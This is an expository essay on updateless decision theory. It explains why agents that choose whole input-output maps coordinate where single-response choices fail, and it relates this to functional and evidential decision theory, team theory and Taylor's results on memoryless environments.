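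Slepnev disagreed, replying that every decision theory needs some way to choose between equally good options and that this is a technical matter. He offered a variant of Dai's problem in which both copies prefer one of the successful pairings to the other. He gave no amounts, but suppose that each copy gets $10 if S returns A on 1 and B on 2, $6 if it returns B on 1 and A on 2, and nothing if the responses match. One map is now best, so an agent that compares maps has no tie to break, but Slepnev held that the original rule still fails.

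An agent that returns B on 1 and A on 2 meets all three of McAllister's conditions but gets $6, when it could have had $10. Copy 1 correctly expects A from copy 2, so it compares $6 for B with $0 for A and returns B. Copy 2 correctly expects B from copy 1 and returns A for the same reason. In Dai's problem, only agents that do as well as possible meet the conditions, but that is because both winning pairings pay the same.

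The original rule may not fail for every sensible agent. Suppose first that each copy holds the other's response fixed, and let b be the probability that copy 1 gives to S(2) = B. Copy 1 then expects 10b from A and 6(1 − b) from B, so it returns A if b is above 3/8. By the same calculation, copy 2 returns B if it gives S(1) = A a probability above 3/8. If neither copy has any idea what the other will do, and each therefore uses a probability of one half, each expects 5 from its response in the better pairing and 3 from its response in the worse one, so they end up with the better pairing. If both are fairly confident of the worse pairing, they will keep to it.

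Now suppose the responses are linked, so that the copies match with probability m whichever option the deciding copy chooses. For copy 1, A is worth 10(1 − m) and B is worth 6(1 − m), and the values are reversed for copy 2. Unless m is one, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and they get $10 each. The unequal payoffs lead the two copies to different options, which the mathematical intuition could not do in Dai's problem.

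So the variant is often easier than the original for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Slepnev's claim that the old rule cannot solve the variant relies on a stricter version of the rule, in which the agent acts only on what it can prove.

### What the agent can prove

Slepnev describes both rules without a mathematical intuition. When an agent that follows the original rule receives an input X, it looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive X take action A, I will get utility U". It then takes the action with the highest utility it has found.

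In the variant, copy 1 needs to complete the statement "if S returns A on 1, each copy gets …". The amount is $10 if S(2) = B and nothing if S(2) = A. The assumption that S(1) = A does not determine S(2), so the agent has no obvious way to prove either amount. The same is true of B, which yields $6 or nothing. The agent therefore has no utility to assign to either response. The higher payoff of one pairing does not help, because the agent cannot prove that its response would lead to that pairing.

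Working out S(2) separately would be circular for copy 1. On the input "2", S searches for a proof about the consequences of S(2), and those depend on S(1), which copy 1 has not yet chosen. A statement about a whole map avoids this circularity. For example, "If S returns A on 1 and B on 2, each copy gets $10" follows from running the world program with those two responses.

Slepnev's explanation of the failure differs from Dai's. Dai assumed that the agent has a belief about how S(1) bears on S(2), and showed that any symmetric belief leads to a tie. In Slepnev's version, the agent does not reach a tie, because a fact about its response to one input is not enough to determine the utility. This explanation covers both Dai's problem and the variant. However, Slepnev says only that there is no obvious proof and does not show that none exists.

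He used two further games to distinguish this difficulty from choosing among several stable outcomes. Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, they win $100 each. If both press button 2, they win $200 each. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing her own choice alone. If Alice and Bob run the same program and receive the same input, the original rule finds the better equilibrium. The statement "If all my instances with this input press button 2, I get $200" is easy to prove because its "if" clause applies to both players.

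In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. The players win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey. But a player told to press button 1 cannot easily prove that obeying is worth $500, because the other player may have received a different instruction, and assuming that a player told to press button 1 does so doesn't settle how the other player responds to that instruction. Slepnev concluded that the revised rule makes more equilibria reachable, and that choosing among equilibria is a separate problem.

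His critic found the second game puzzling, since obeying is plainly better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. In fact, obeying is never worse, even in that case. Let c be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and d the probability that the other obeys if this one does not. Obeying is worth 100 + 400c, which is at least 100, and disobeying is worth 100d, which is at most 100. The two are equal only if c is zero and d is one, so that each player is certain to do the opposite of the other. An agent with almost any other probabilities would obey. The critic also had doubts about the first game, and suspected that the original rule solves it only by assuming that the players' choices are correlated.

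The two were applying the rule to different kinds of agent. Slepnev preferred proofs because they separate what is known about the two theories from what people hope a mathematical intuition would do. He conceded that with a mathematical intuition the difference between the rules might become less clear, and that the original rule might then solve problems it cannot solve by proof. He wrote that the only way to find out is to formalise the mathematical intuition.

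## Choosing the whole map and looking up the response

Dai's remedy, which he called UDT1.1, was to make the agent choose a whole input-output map before it considers its input. When it receives X, the agent first works out how the worlds would run under each map it could implement. It then picks the best map and returns the response that map gives for X.

### The calculation

McAllister gets from the original rule to the new one with two changes. He adds a set I of maps, each of which could be the one the algorithm is implementing, for all the algorithm knows. He also has the mathematical intuition take a map f in place of an input and an output, so that M(f, E) is the probability that the worlds would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The agent then does the following:

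1. It computes EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E) for every map f in I.
2. It takes a map f* with the highest total.
3. On input X, it returns f*(X).

The first two steps do not depend on X, so McAllister has the agent carry them out in advance and remember f*. After that, the agent never needs to compute another expected utility. In Dai's description, the agent carries out these steps when the input arrives. The response is the same either way, provided the agent would reach the same f* each time.

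Under the original rule, the agent had to estimate how it would respond to other inputs before it could value a response to this one. A map already includes those other responses, so the agent no longer needs the estimate. This solves the problem in the coin example, where the two requests have to match and an agent convinced that it always asks for $10 keeps asking for $10. An agent that compares maps finds that "always $20" is worth 20, "always $10" is worth 10, and the two mixed maps are worth nothing, so it asks for $20 regardless of what it used to believe about itself.

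The mathematical intuition is still needed for many tasks, such as estimating a predictor's accuracy. It must also still work out the consequences of false suppositions, because S implements only one map and the agent considers what would follow if S implemented others.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that a similar change to their own theory does not remove this puzzle. They imagine an agent that asks which of several other decision functions it would do best to have, and then imitates that one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Her prediction is about the agent's actual function, so to evaluate a different function, the agent has to imagine her treating its actual function as if it behaved like the other one. This is again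 a false supposition about its own behaviour.

Nesov worried instead that a map from inputs to outputs cannot represent a strategy for a back-and-forth exchange, where each new input from the environment depends on the agent's last output. Dai answered that an input contains the agent's entire memory of the past as well as its current perceptions. One map therefore has an entry for every point the exchange could reach.

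### Solving the two-copy problem

In Dai's problem, the two copies get $10 each if they choose different options, and utility is the sum of their winnings. There are four maps, named here by their responses to "1" and "2" in that order.

| Map | Response to "1" | Response to "2" | Each copy gets | EU(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 | 0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 | 20 |
| BA | B | A | $10 | 20 |
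| BB | B | B | $0 | 0 |

Both copies compute the same table, because it doesn't depend on which number a copy received. AB and BA tie. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose AB. Copy 1 looks up A, copy 2 looks up B, and they get $10 each.

Breaking ties alphabetically did not help the single-response agent, because it applied the rule to responses and so returned A on both inputs. An agent that applies the rule to maps chooses AB, which gives the two numbers different responses. Reverse alphabetical order would work just as well, since both copies would then choose BA.

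A tie-break fails if it can come out differently for the two copies. Suppose each copy tosses its own coin to decide between AB and BA. Half the time they choose the same map and win. The rest of the time, one follows AB and the other BA, so they return the same option and get nothing. They average $5 each, the same as if they had ignored their numbers and tossed a coin between A and B.

Choosing a whole map also works when the absent-minded driver receives random strings. A driver who searches the maps in a fixed order always finds the same one of the three best maps first, for example "exit on string 1 only". He then uses that map at both intersections, whatever strings he receives there.

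### Whole strategies in 2009

Dai had come close to this rule six months earlier. The giant lookup table he described in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory* is an input-output map, and looking up its entry for X is the last step of the 2010 rule. He proposed the table because he wanted a decision algorithm without exceptions, and he thought S could avoid them by always doing what its creator would want.

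However, the creator chooses the map in this proposal, which someone nicknamed "pass the buck" decision theory. Dai specified that the creator would use its own decision theory, prior, utility function and memory at the time of coding. Another commenter tested the idea on a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega makes its prediction before the creator starts work. If the creator considers only what the program will cause, it concludes that the prediction can no longer change and writes "refuse" in the table. Dai agreed that S would then refuse. The 2010 rule doesn't need a creator, because the agent ranks the maps itself.

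In another discussion that year, Nesov defined an updateless theory as one that chooses a whole strategy, which is a complete function from states of knowledge to actions. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory instead chooses an action in each state of knowledge. Nesov thought his definition rather empty, because an agent that chooses its whole strategy at the start is consistent almost by definition, and the definition leaves out how to choose the strategy.

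Yudkowsky replied that Dai's theory was more than that, because it made the correct decision locally and didn't have to choose a strategy once and for all from a privileged vantage point. Nesov also thought of the theory as local. An agent would make each decision to get the best overall result given the other decisions, and the decisions would be coordinated through their common algorithm and the logical dependencies between them. Both men therefore saw value in making decisions locally, which Dai gave up the following February when he found a case where two copies could not coordinate in this way.

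Later usage follows the revised rule. In an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry last updated in August 2016, Yudkowsky defines updateless theories as those that maximise over policies, and credits Dai and Nesov with inventing them. He writes that a theory that updates can be fairly judged only on problems where the payoff depends solely on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually gets, while an updateless theory can also be judged on problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given inputs it never receives.

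### What the instances must have in common

The copies succeed because they do the same calculation and get the same f*. Dai claimed this only for agents that already have the same source code and preferences. Copies of one program normally also share a prior, a mathematical intuition, a search order and a tie-breaking rule, and a difference in any one of these can make them fail.

Even exact copies can search in different orders if they search at random. Dai suggested in 2009 that S could generate random maps and keep a good one. In the two-copy problem, one copy might find AB first while the other found BA. To be sure of choosing the same map, they would have to use the same random numbers.

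A modest disagreement about probabilities can be just as costly. Suppose Omega pays each copy $10 for one of the winning pairings and $6 for the other, without revealing which is which. If copy 1 thinks it 60 per cent likely that AB is the better-paid pairing, it values AB at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = $8.40 and BA at $7.60. If copy 2 thinks it only 40 per cent likely, it values AB at $7.60 and BA at $8.40. Copy 1 then chooses AB and copy 2 chooses BA, so both return A. They get nothing, although either would have expected $7.60 from going along with the other's choice.

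Two copies of S could disagree like this if each updated on private evidence before ranking the maps. The whole-map rule therefore depends on the agent being updateless. If every instance ranks the maps by the prior alone, its observations cannot change its ranking.

### Different preferences

In Dai's example with the options C and D, the agents get a payoff only if their choices differ, in which case the one that chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Suppose the agents are numbered 1 and 2, and each applies the whole-map rule with its own payoff as its utility. Agent 1 prefers the map that gives D on 1 and C on 2, because it gets 5 from that map and only 4 from the reverse. Agent 2 prefers the reverse map for the same reason. Each agent then looks up its own number in the map it prefers and finds D, so both get nothing because both chose D.

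The agents fail here because each knows whose payoff it wants before it ranks the maps. A single program that cared about the payoff of whichever agent it turned out to be, and considered itself equally likely to be each one, would value each successful map at 4.5. It could then use a shared tie-break to choose between them.

Dai doubted that his fix could be extended to agents with different code and different preferences. He called it a major unsolved problem to explain how such agents could reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own preferences and took logical correlations into account. Those correlations had just proved too weak for two copies with the same preferences, so he thought the problem might have no solution in that form. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and finding out how to get the agents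 to join.

In the example with C and D, two agents that agreed to maximise the sum of their payoffs would value both successful maps at 9 and could break the tie together. One agent would still get 4 and the other 5. A commenter thought such problems were easy if the agents can transfer utility (here, the one with 5 could give the other 0.5). He had given up on the case where they can't, because he found many proposed solutions in the literature but no clear winner.

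### Different programs with the same aim

Another difficulty arises when two agents want the same outcome but run different programs. Each program's choice of map fixes only its own responses, so its mathematical intuition has to estimate what the other program will do.

McAllister's example with card suits shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the ♠ agent's program puts ♠ first, so it chooses the map that gives A for ♠ and B for ♣. The ♣ agent's program puts ♣ first, so it chooses the map that gives A for ♣ and B for ♠. Either map would win if both agents used it, but each agent looks up its own label in its own map, so both return A.

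McAllister thought the difficulty would disappear if each agent had access to the other's source code. Without that access, it helps to guess at a common convention. One commenter observed that the other agent might come from a similar culture and use a standard pairing, such as 1 with A and 2 with B. Suppose it does so with probability s, and otherwise chooses one of the two pairings at random. An agent that uses the standard pairing then wins with probability s + (1 − s)/2, for an expected 5 + 5s dollars. Even a small chance of a shared convention therefore makes the standard pairing better than tossing a coin.

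### When the inputs are identical

If Omega does not number the copies, the only deterministic maps are "return A" and "return B", and both are worth nothing. The whole-map rule can't improve on this, because a map gives only one response to each input.

If a map can instead return A with probability p, each copy's expected payoff is 10 · 2p(1 − p), which is again at most $5. The draws have to be independent, because two copies that run the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed will always return the same response.

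Random strings cannot replace the numbers. If each copy gets its own string of 20 random bits, the chance that the two strings are the same is less than one in a million, but no map from strings to options earns more than $5 on average. If a map returns A on a fraction p of the strings, the copies choose different options with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The numbers work because a copy that reads "1" can infer that the other reads "2", whereas a copy can infer nothing about the other's random string from its own.

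Labels can also be partly informative. Suppose both copies use AB, but each has an independent probability e of misreading its number. They win if both read correctly or both misread, so each has an expected payoff of 10[(1 − e)² + e²] dollars. An error rate of one in ten reduces the expected payoff from $10 to $8.20. At an error rate of one half, the reading gives no information about the number, and the expected payoff is $5.

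Random strings become useful if the copies can communicate. In a discussion of a similar problem, a commenter familiar with distributed computing (the study of many machines running one algorithm) described a standard procedure. Each copy tosses a coin n times, treats the results as a number and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number returns one option and the other copy returns the second. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses once more to choose. The copies return different options with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so with ten tosses they would average more than $9.99 each.

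Communication doesn't help exact copies that lack independent randomness, because each would receive a message identical to the one it sent. Dai's problem forbids communication, so unnumbered copies cannot average more than $5 in it.

### Functional decision theory

The choice between single responses and whole maps also arises in functional decision theory, a later theory. Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's work among its precursors. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. It asks which output would have the best results, accounting for how that output would change everything that depends on the function, including other agents' predictions of it.

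Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as a choice among actions. For each action, the agent imagines how the world would be if its function returned that action, and it takes the action whose imagined world is best. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version in which the agent compares policies, which map observations to actions. They add that this makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas, but not in any their paper discusses.

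They do not name the dilemmas, but Dai's two-copy problem fits the description. Most of their examples depend on a single response. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for instance, the predictor fills the large box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind if it sees that both boxes are full. The prediction concerns only the response to that observation, so the agent can choose it without considering its responses to other observations.

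MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the choice of a whole map part of the definition. They draw a decision problem as a causal graph and add a node D̃ for the agent's decision rule, which determines its action D given what it observes. Their functional decision theorist chooses the rule with the highest value of

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

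A causal decision theorist instead chooses the action with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

Here "do" means setting a variable directly, without treating its value as evidence about what caused it. Unlike the functional formula, the causal formula includes the agent's observations.

The definition must also specify what else changes when the agent's rule changes. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish physical from logical causation. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same source code. Under physical causation, changing how the agent's own copy of the code compiles does not affect the twin. If causation is logical, the change applies to the code wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too.

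Dai's copies need to use the logical notion as well as choose a whole map. A copy that held the other's map fixed would choose AB if it expected the other to choose AB, and BA if it expected BA. The copies would then have the same trouble agreeing on a map that they had coordinating their responses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) also mentions policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights.

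### Evidential decision theory

An evidential decision theorist treats her action as evidence about the world and takes the action that would be the best news. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend this theory to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden fact may influence both what the agent does and what it sees. To predict its next observation, the agent can condition on the history so far together with either its next action, which they call action-evidential decision theory, or its whole future policy, which they call policy-evidential decision theory.

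The two versions of the theory disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of being infected. Seeing a doctor lowers utility by 4 units and removes the parasite, while an untreated infection lowers it by 10. If the agent does not see the doctor, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so petting is evidence of infection, and both versions plan not to pet.

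The action-evidential agent learns nothing about its health from skipping the doctor. It values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, compared with −4 for going, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It treats this as evidence of health, which lowers its probability of infection from 50 to about 35 per cent. It therefore values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and does not go.

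The policy-evidential agent makes the worse choice, because planning not to pet kittens does not protect anyone from the parasite. If half of all agents are infected, those who follow this policy lose 5 on average, while those who see the doctor lose 4. Choosing among whole policies is therefore not an improvement in itself. It helps Dai's copies because the map they choose determines what both of them do.

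Neither evidential version is updateless. Everitt and colleagues show this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the policy-evidential agent at first values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, the same as "don't look, and take one box". But if it looks and sees the million, it recalculates from that history and values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000. It would then abandon its plan, and because it can foresee this, it avoids looking. After looking, an agent that follows Dai's revised rule would give its map's response to a full box, without ranking the policies again.

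Everitt and colleagues also prove that causal decision theory has only one sequential version. A causal agent does not treat its actions as evidence, so its plans for later actions do not change what it expects to observe next. The result holds for causal graphs in which actions affect only what comes after them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs leave out the logical connection between an agent and an opponent running the same source code. Dai's two copies are connected in this way.

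## When separate choices reach the best map and when they stop short

Dai's two copies fail under the original rule because each response earns the reward only when combined with the right response to the other number. In many problems, the responses do not depend on one another, so an agent that chooses them one at a time gets the best map. Separate choices can also succeed when the responses do depend on one another. These cases are easier to tell apart if we treat each input as a player in a game.

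### One player for each input

The player for input x makes one move, the response f(x). Instances that share an input count as one player because they cannot respond differently. The moves form a map f, and every player gets the same payoff, EU(f). On the fixed reading of the single-response rule, each player picks the best move given the moves she expects from the others. An agent that follows the whole-map rule picks all the moves together.

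The players want the same thing only because the agent is updateless. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updated would care only about its balance under the coin result it saw, so the player who sees "heads" and the player who sees "tails" would have different aims.

Economists and control engineers use the word "team" for a group of decision makers who share one payoff but have different information. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* states that a team can be represented as one rational individual with imperfect recall if its members agree on beliefs and preferences but cannot share all their information. Results about teams therefore bear on an agent whose instances receive different inputs.

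A map is locally optimal if no player can improve it by changing her own move, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the shared-payoff game. Every best map is locally optimal, because changing its response to one input gives another map, which cannot be worth more. If there are finitely many maps, at least one is best, so at least one is locally optimal. The absent-minded driver had no such guarantee when he considered changing his action at only one intersection, because that test let him respond differently to the same input.

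An agent that correctly expects to follow a best map on every other input has no reason to depart from it on this one, but it may have no reason to follow it either, because another response may do equally well. Suppose there are two inputs and two possible responses, A and B, and the agent gets 0 if it returns B on both inputs and 1 otherwise. Three of the four maps are then best. If the agent expects at each input to return A on the other, A and B tie, and breaking ties in favour of B makes it return B on both. Correct expectations would secure the best map if each of its responses were strictly better than the alternatives.

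### All high or all low

A locally optimal map need not be a best map. Suppose an agent has three possible inputs and can respond "high" or "low" to each. It gets 2 if all three responses are "high", 1 if all three are "low", and 0 otherwise.

| Responses of "high" | Number of maps | EU(f) | Value after the best single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
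| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing any one response in the all-low map lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so the map is locally optimal even though it is worth half as much as all-high. Changing two responses together doesn't help either, so an agent has to change all three at once to do better.

*Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) extends one-at-a-time optimisation by having groups of m decision makers take turns making joint decisions. In the three-player example, groups of two would stay at all-low. A group of three would switch to all-high, but it contains every player, so its joint decision is a choice among whole maps.

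The problem grows with the number of inputs. With four inputs, the six maps with two "high" and two "low" responses are worth nothing, and so is every map one change away from them. These six maps are therefore locally optimal, although they are worth less than all-low. With ten inputs, 1,002 of the 1,024 maps are worth nothing, and no single change improves them.

An agent that chooses separately need not do badly. With three inputs, suppose the agent gives an independent probability q to responding "high" on each of the other two. On the fixed reading, "high" is worth 2q² and "low" is worth (1 − q)², so the agent returns "high" if q is above about 41 per cent. An agent with no idea what it does elsewhere would set q at one half, return "high" every time and get 2. With eleven inputs the threshold rises to about 48 per cent, so expecting "low" only slightly more than "high" is enough to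 outweigh the larger payoff for "high".

An agent that is certain all its responses match does even better, because it compares 2 with 1. But Dai's two copies get nothing if they have the same certainty, so giving every agent this belief would not work.

### Wrong expectations and the wrong equilibrium

Dai's problem and the all-low map illustrate different failures. If both copies return A because each expected B from the other, both hold a false belief. An agent that returns "low" on all three inputs because it expects to do so has only true beliefs, so it would never find an expectation to correct by studying its own source code.

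The resulting map helps to separate failures caused by wrong expectations from those that correct expectations would not prevent. If every player has correct expectations and picks her best move, no single change can improve the map. So if a single change would improve it, some player must have had wrong expectations. If no single change would improve it but a better map exists, correct expectations are not enough, and the agent needs a way to choose among locally optimal maps.

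McAllister's conditions on the mathematical intuition make the expectations correct, but they do not determine which locally optimal map results. They are therefore enough for Dai's two-copy problem but not for Slepnev's variant.

Slepnev's critic asked whether agents needed the revised rule to select an equilibrium or to reach any equilibrium at all. Dai's revision does both if the agents share a tie-break, because an agent that ranks whole maps cannot mispredict its responses to other inputs. It also picks a best map rather than one that is only locally optimal.

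*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) discusses a similar idea in human cooperation. It contrasts the usual assumption that each person acts on her own preferences and beliefs with a small literature that counts teams as agents. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks which combination of actions would be best for the team and then does her part. In the three-input game, she would find that all-high is best and return "high". People need some reason to think of themselves as a team, whereas the instances of an updateless agent already rank outcomes by the same utility function and the same prior.

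### Problems whose payoffs add up

Separate choices are safe when each response makes its own contribution to the total. In symbols, this means that

EU(f) = c + Σ_x g_x(f(x))

Here c is a constant and g_x(y) is what the response y to input x contributes. If the agent changes its response to x from y to y′, the total changes by g_x(y′) − g_x(y), whatever it does on other inputs. The agent can therefore assume any responses to the other inputs and still find the best response to x by comparing the candidates.

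The agent can find a best map by choosing the response with the highest value of g_x for each input x. With |X| inputs and |Y| responses, this requires |X|·|Y| evaluations, while evaluating every map separately requires |Y| to the power |X|. For ten inputs and three responses, that is 30 evaluations instead of 59,049.

When there are two inputs with two possible responses each, the payoff is additive exactly when the payoffs for AA and BB have the same sum as the payoffs for AB and BA. In Dai's problem the first sum is 0 and the second is 40, so the payoff is not additive. In counterfactual mugging it is additive, because the response to "tails" contributes nothing to the payoff.

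The guarantee depends on the fixed reading. Suppose returning A on x is worth 1, returning B on x′ is worth 10, and every other response is worth 0. The best map returns A on x and B on x′, for a total of 11. On the linked reading, an agent convinced that it returns the same response on both inputs would value A at 1 and B at 10 when it receives x. It would return B on both inputs and get 10. Its belief that the responses match would be true, although nothing in the problem requires them to match.

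Additivity is also a stronger condition than the agent needs. In Slepnev's game of buttons and instructions, obeying adds $100 if the other player disobeys and $400 if the other player obeys, so the contributions are not independent, but obeying is better in both cases. On the fixed reading, an agent reaches the best map whenever each input has one response that is best whatever the agent does on other inputs.

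### Why the urn gives Bayesian predictions

Dai's urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the additive form. Let h be the history of draws so far, P(h) the prior probability of that history, and ρ_h the share of red among the balls that remain. If f(h) is the probability the agent gives to red on the next draw, its expected logarithmic score is

EU(f) = Σ_h P(h) · [ρ_h log₂ f(h) + (1 − ρ_h) log₂(1 − f(h))]

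The predictions don't affect which balls come out, so P(h) is the same for every map. Each term depends on only one prediction. The term for h is highest when ρ_h/f(h) = (1 − ρ_h)/(1 − f(h)), so f(h) = ρ_h.

Updating on h would remove the other terms and rescale this one, so the best prediction wouldn't change. The same is true of any problem where the chance of receiving an input doesn't depend on the map and the payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one response.

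The urn also shows how much work separate choices can save. The agent has to make a prediction after each of 671 different colour histories. If it considers whole percentages from 0 to 100, choosing each prediction separately takes 67,771 evaluations, while the number of maps has 1,345 digits. Dai's idea of searching through random maps would also take far longer than choosing one prediction at a time. A random prediction has at most a one in ten chance of being within five percentage points of the right answer, so the chance that a random map is this close on every history is at most one in 10⁶⁷¹.

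An agent that follows the best map gets the same total score in every run. The ten balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour orders, and the probabilities the agent gives to the colours it sees always multiply to 1/252. The total is therefore −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, which is the final score in Dai's printed sample run. An agent that always gave each colour a probability of one half would score −10.

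Small changes to the rules would break the additive form. If someone arranged the balls after predicting what the agent would say, P(h) would depend on the whole map. If the agent won a prize only when its total score passed a threshold, the value of a bold prediction now would depend on its later predictions. In either case, the share of red balls might no longer be the best prediction.

### Teams with smooth payoffs

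Choosing responses separately can be safe even when they interact. The main result of this kind comes from team theory, in Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a discussion paper published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. Team theorists call a plan person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it by changing only her own part, and team-optimal if no other plan is better. In a static team, no member's action affects what another member observes. Each member can then choose her response to each observation separately, so person-by-person optimality amounts to local optimality.

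*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits Radner with the first theorem to connect the two kinds of optimality. The theorem is about costs, but we state it here for payoffs. The responses must be numbers or lists of numbers, and the payoff must be differentiable and concave in them, meaning that the payoff halfway between two sets of responses is never below the average of their payoffs. Under some further technical conditions, a plan is then best for the team if no member can improve it by changing only their own response. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed one of Radner's conditions, local finiteness, which excludes some applications. A version in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) adds that the best plan is unique if the payoff is strictly concave.

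If a better map existed, moving every response a small step towards it would raise the payoff, because the payoff is concave. For a smooth function, the effect of several small changes made together is close to the sum of their separate effects. If none of the separate changes helps, their sum cannot help either, so no better map exists.

This argument fails if the payoff has a kink. Suppose two people each lift one end of a table, and the payoff is the height of the lower end. The payoff is concave, but when both ends are on the floor, neither person can raise the payoff by lifting alone. The same is true whenever the table is level.

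A smooth example shows how separate choices can coordinate. Two numbered instances each return a number, and the agent loses the square of the difference between their sum and an unknown quantity θ. θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each instance's reading is θ plus an independent error that also has variance 1. On its own, an instance would estimate θ as half of its reading, but if both return that estimate, the expected loss is 1/2. If the other instance returns k times its reading, the best response is to return (1 − k)/2 times one's own. When k is 1/3, each instance's rule is the best response to the other's, and the expected loss is 1/3. The two instances cannot do better, because their numbers then add up to a third of the sum of the readings, which is the best estimate of θ from both readings together.

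The answer is a fixed multiple of the reading. This agrees with a result of Radner's, reported in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, that some optimal policies are linear if all the random variables are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic.

Even here the instances can fail if they follow different best plans. Instance 1 could add 1 to its number and instance 2 could subtract 1 from its own without changing the sum. But if instance 1 adds 1 and instance 2 leaves its number unadjusted, the expected loss rises from 1/3 to 4/3. The payoff is concave but not strictly concave, which leaves many equally good plans. A small penalty for returning large numbers would leave only one best plan.

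Radner's theorem does not apply to Dai's two copies, because no response lies halfway between A and B. Randomising supplies responses in between, but the payoff is still not concave. If copy 1 returns A with probability a and copy 2 returns A with probability b, each copy's expected payoff is 10(a + b − 2ab) dollars. When both probabilities are one half, this is $5, and it stays at $5 if only one of them changes. Changing them to 1 and 0 raises it to $10. Randomising therefore adds a locally optimal map that is not the best, which the deterministic version does not have.

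For yes-or-no decisions, *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* gives sufficient conditions for one-at-a-time optimisation to reach the team optimum, and an algorithm can check these conditions in polynomial time. For some of the problems the paper covers, the optimisation has to start from a suitable map. In the three-input game, for instance, it reaches all-high from any map with at least two "high" responses. No efficient method is likely to work for every team problem, because Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard.

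The restriction to static teams matters too. If one member's action affects what another observes, the problem can sometimes be rewritten as a static one by treating the observations as independent and moving a correction into the cost. But the corrected cost may not be convex, even if the original was.

### Local choices without memory

Jessica Taylor proved a related result for the kinds of problem that led to updateless decision theory. In *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, the world moves through a series of states until it reaches a final state with some utility. In each state before the final one, the agent makes an observation and takes an action. It has no memory of earlier observations. For each observation, a policy assigns a probability to each action. The absent-minded driver fits this description, and so do Newcomb's problem and counterfactual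 mugging if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

In the title, CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which in this setting weights each state by how often the agent expects to visit it. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under the current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a on one visit to s and follows the policy from then on. On making observation o, the agent ranks its actions by

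Σ_s N(s) · Q(s, a)

where the sum covers the states in which it would observe o. Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, for every observation, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest total.

Taylor proves that every policy with the highest expected utility at the start passes this test. Suppose a policy fails on observation o, so that it sometimes takes a when a′ has a higher total. Moving a small amount of probability ε from a to a′ changes the expected utility by about ε[Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] for each visit to a state s that produces o. Added up over the expected visits, the change is about ε times the difference between the two totals, which is positive. The new policy is therefore better, so the original was not optimal.

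For the driver who continues with probability 2/3, the weights on the two intersections are 1 and 2/3. These weights have the same ratio as the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 in Aumann and colleagues' one-intersection test, so he passes Taylor's test too.

Some policies pass the test without being optimal. A critic of the approach changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for reaching the end of the road. A driver whose policy is always to exit is certain he is at the first intersection. If he continues once, he expects to exit at the next intersection and get 0, so he exits and gets 1, even though he would get 2 if he always continued.

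The single-response rule avoids this mistake because it changes the response at both intersections and compares 1 with 2. Taylor's test allows a change on a single visit, so it is weaker than a test that changes the response to one input everywhere. A policy can therefore be locally optimal in Taylor's sense without being locally optimal in the shared-payoff game.

A commenter on Taylor's post showed that optimal policies also pass an evidential test, in which a new response to o applies every time the agent observes o. The weights for the agent's location then cancel out, leaving the ordinary expected utility of the changed policy. Another commenter replied that this was close to Dai's original rule, except that the agent is certain that its responses to other observations will not change. The first commenter agreed that such an agent would coordinate poorly across different observations,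 and thought that consistent preferences over entire policies required judging them from the agent's starting point.

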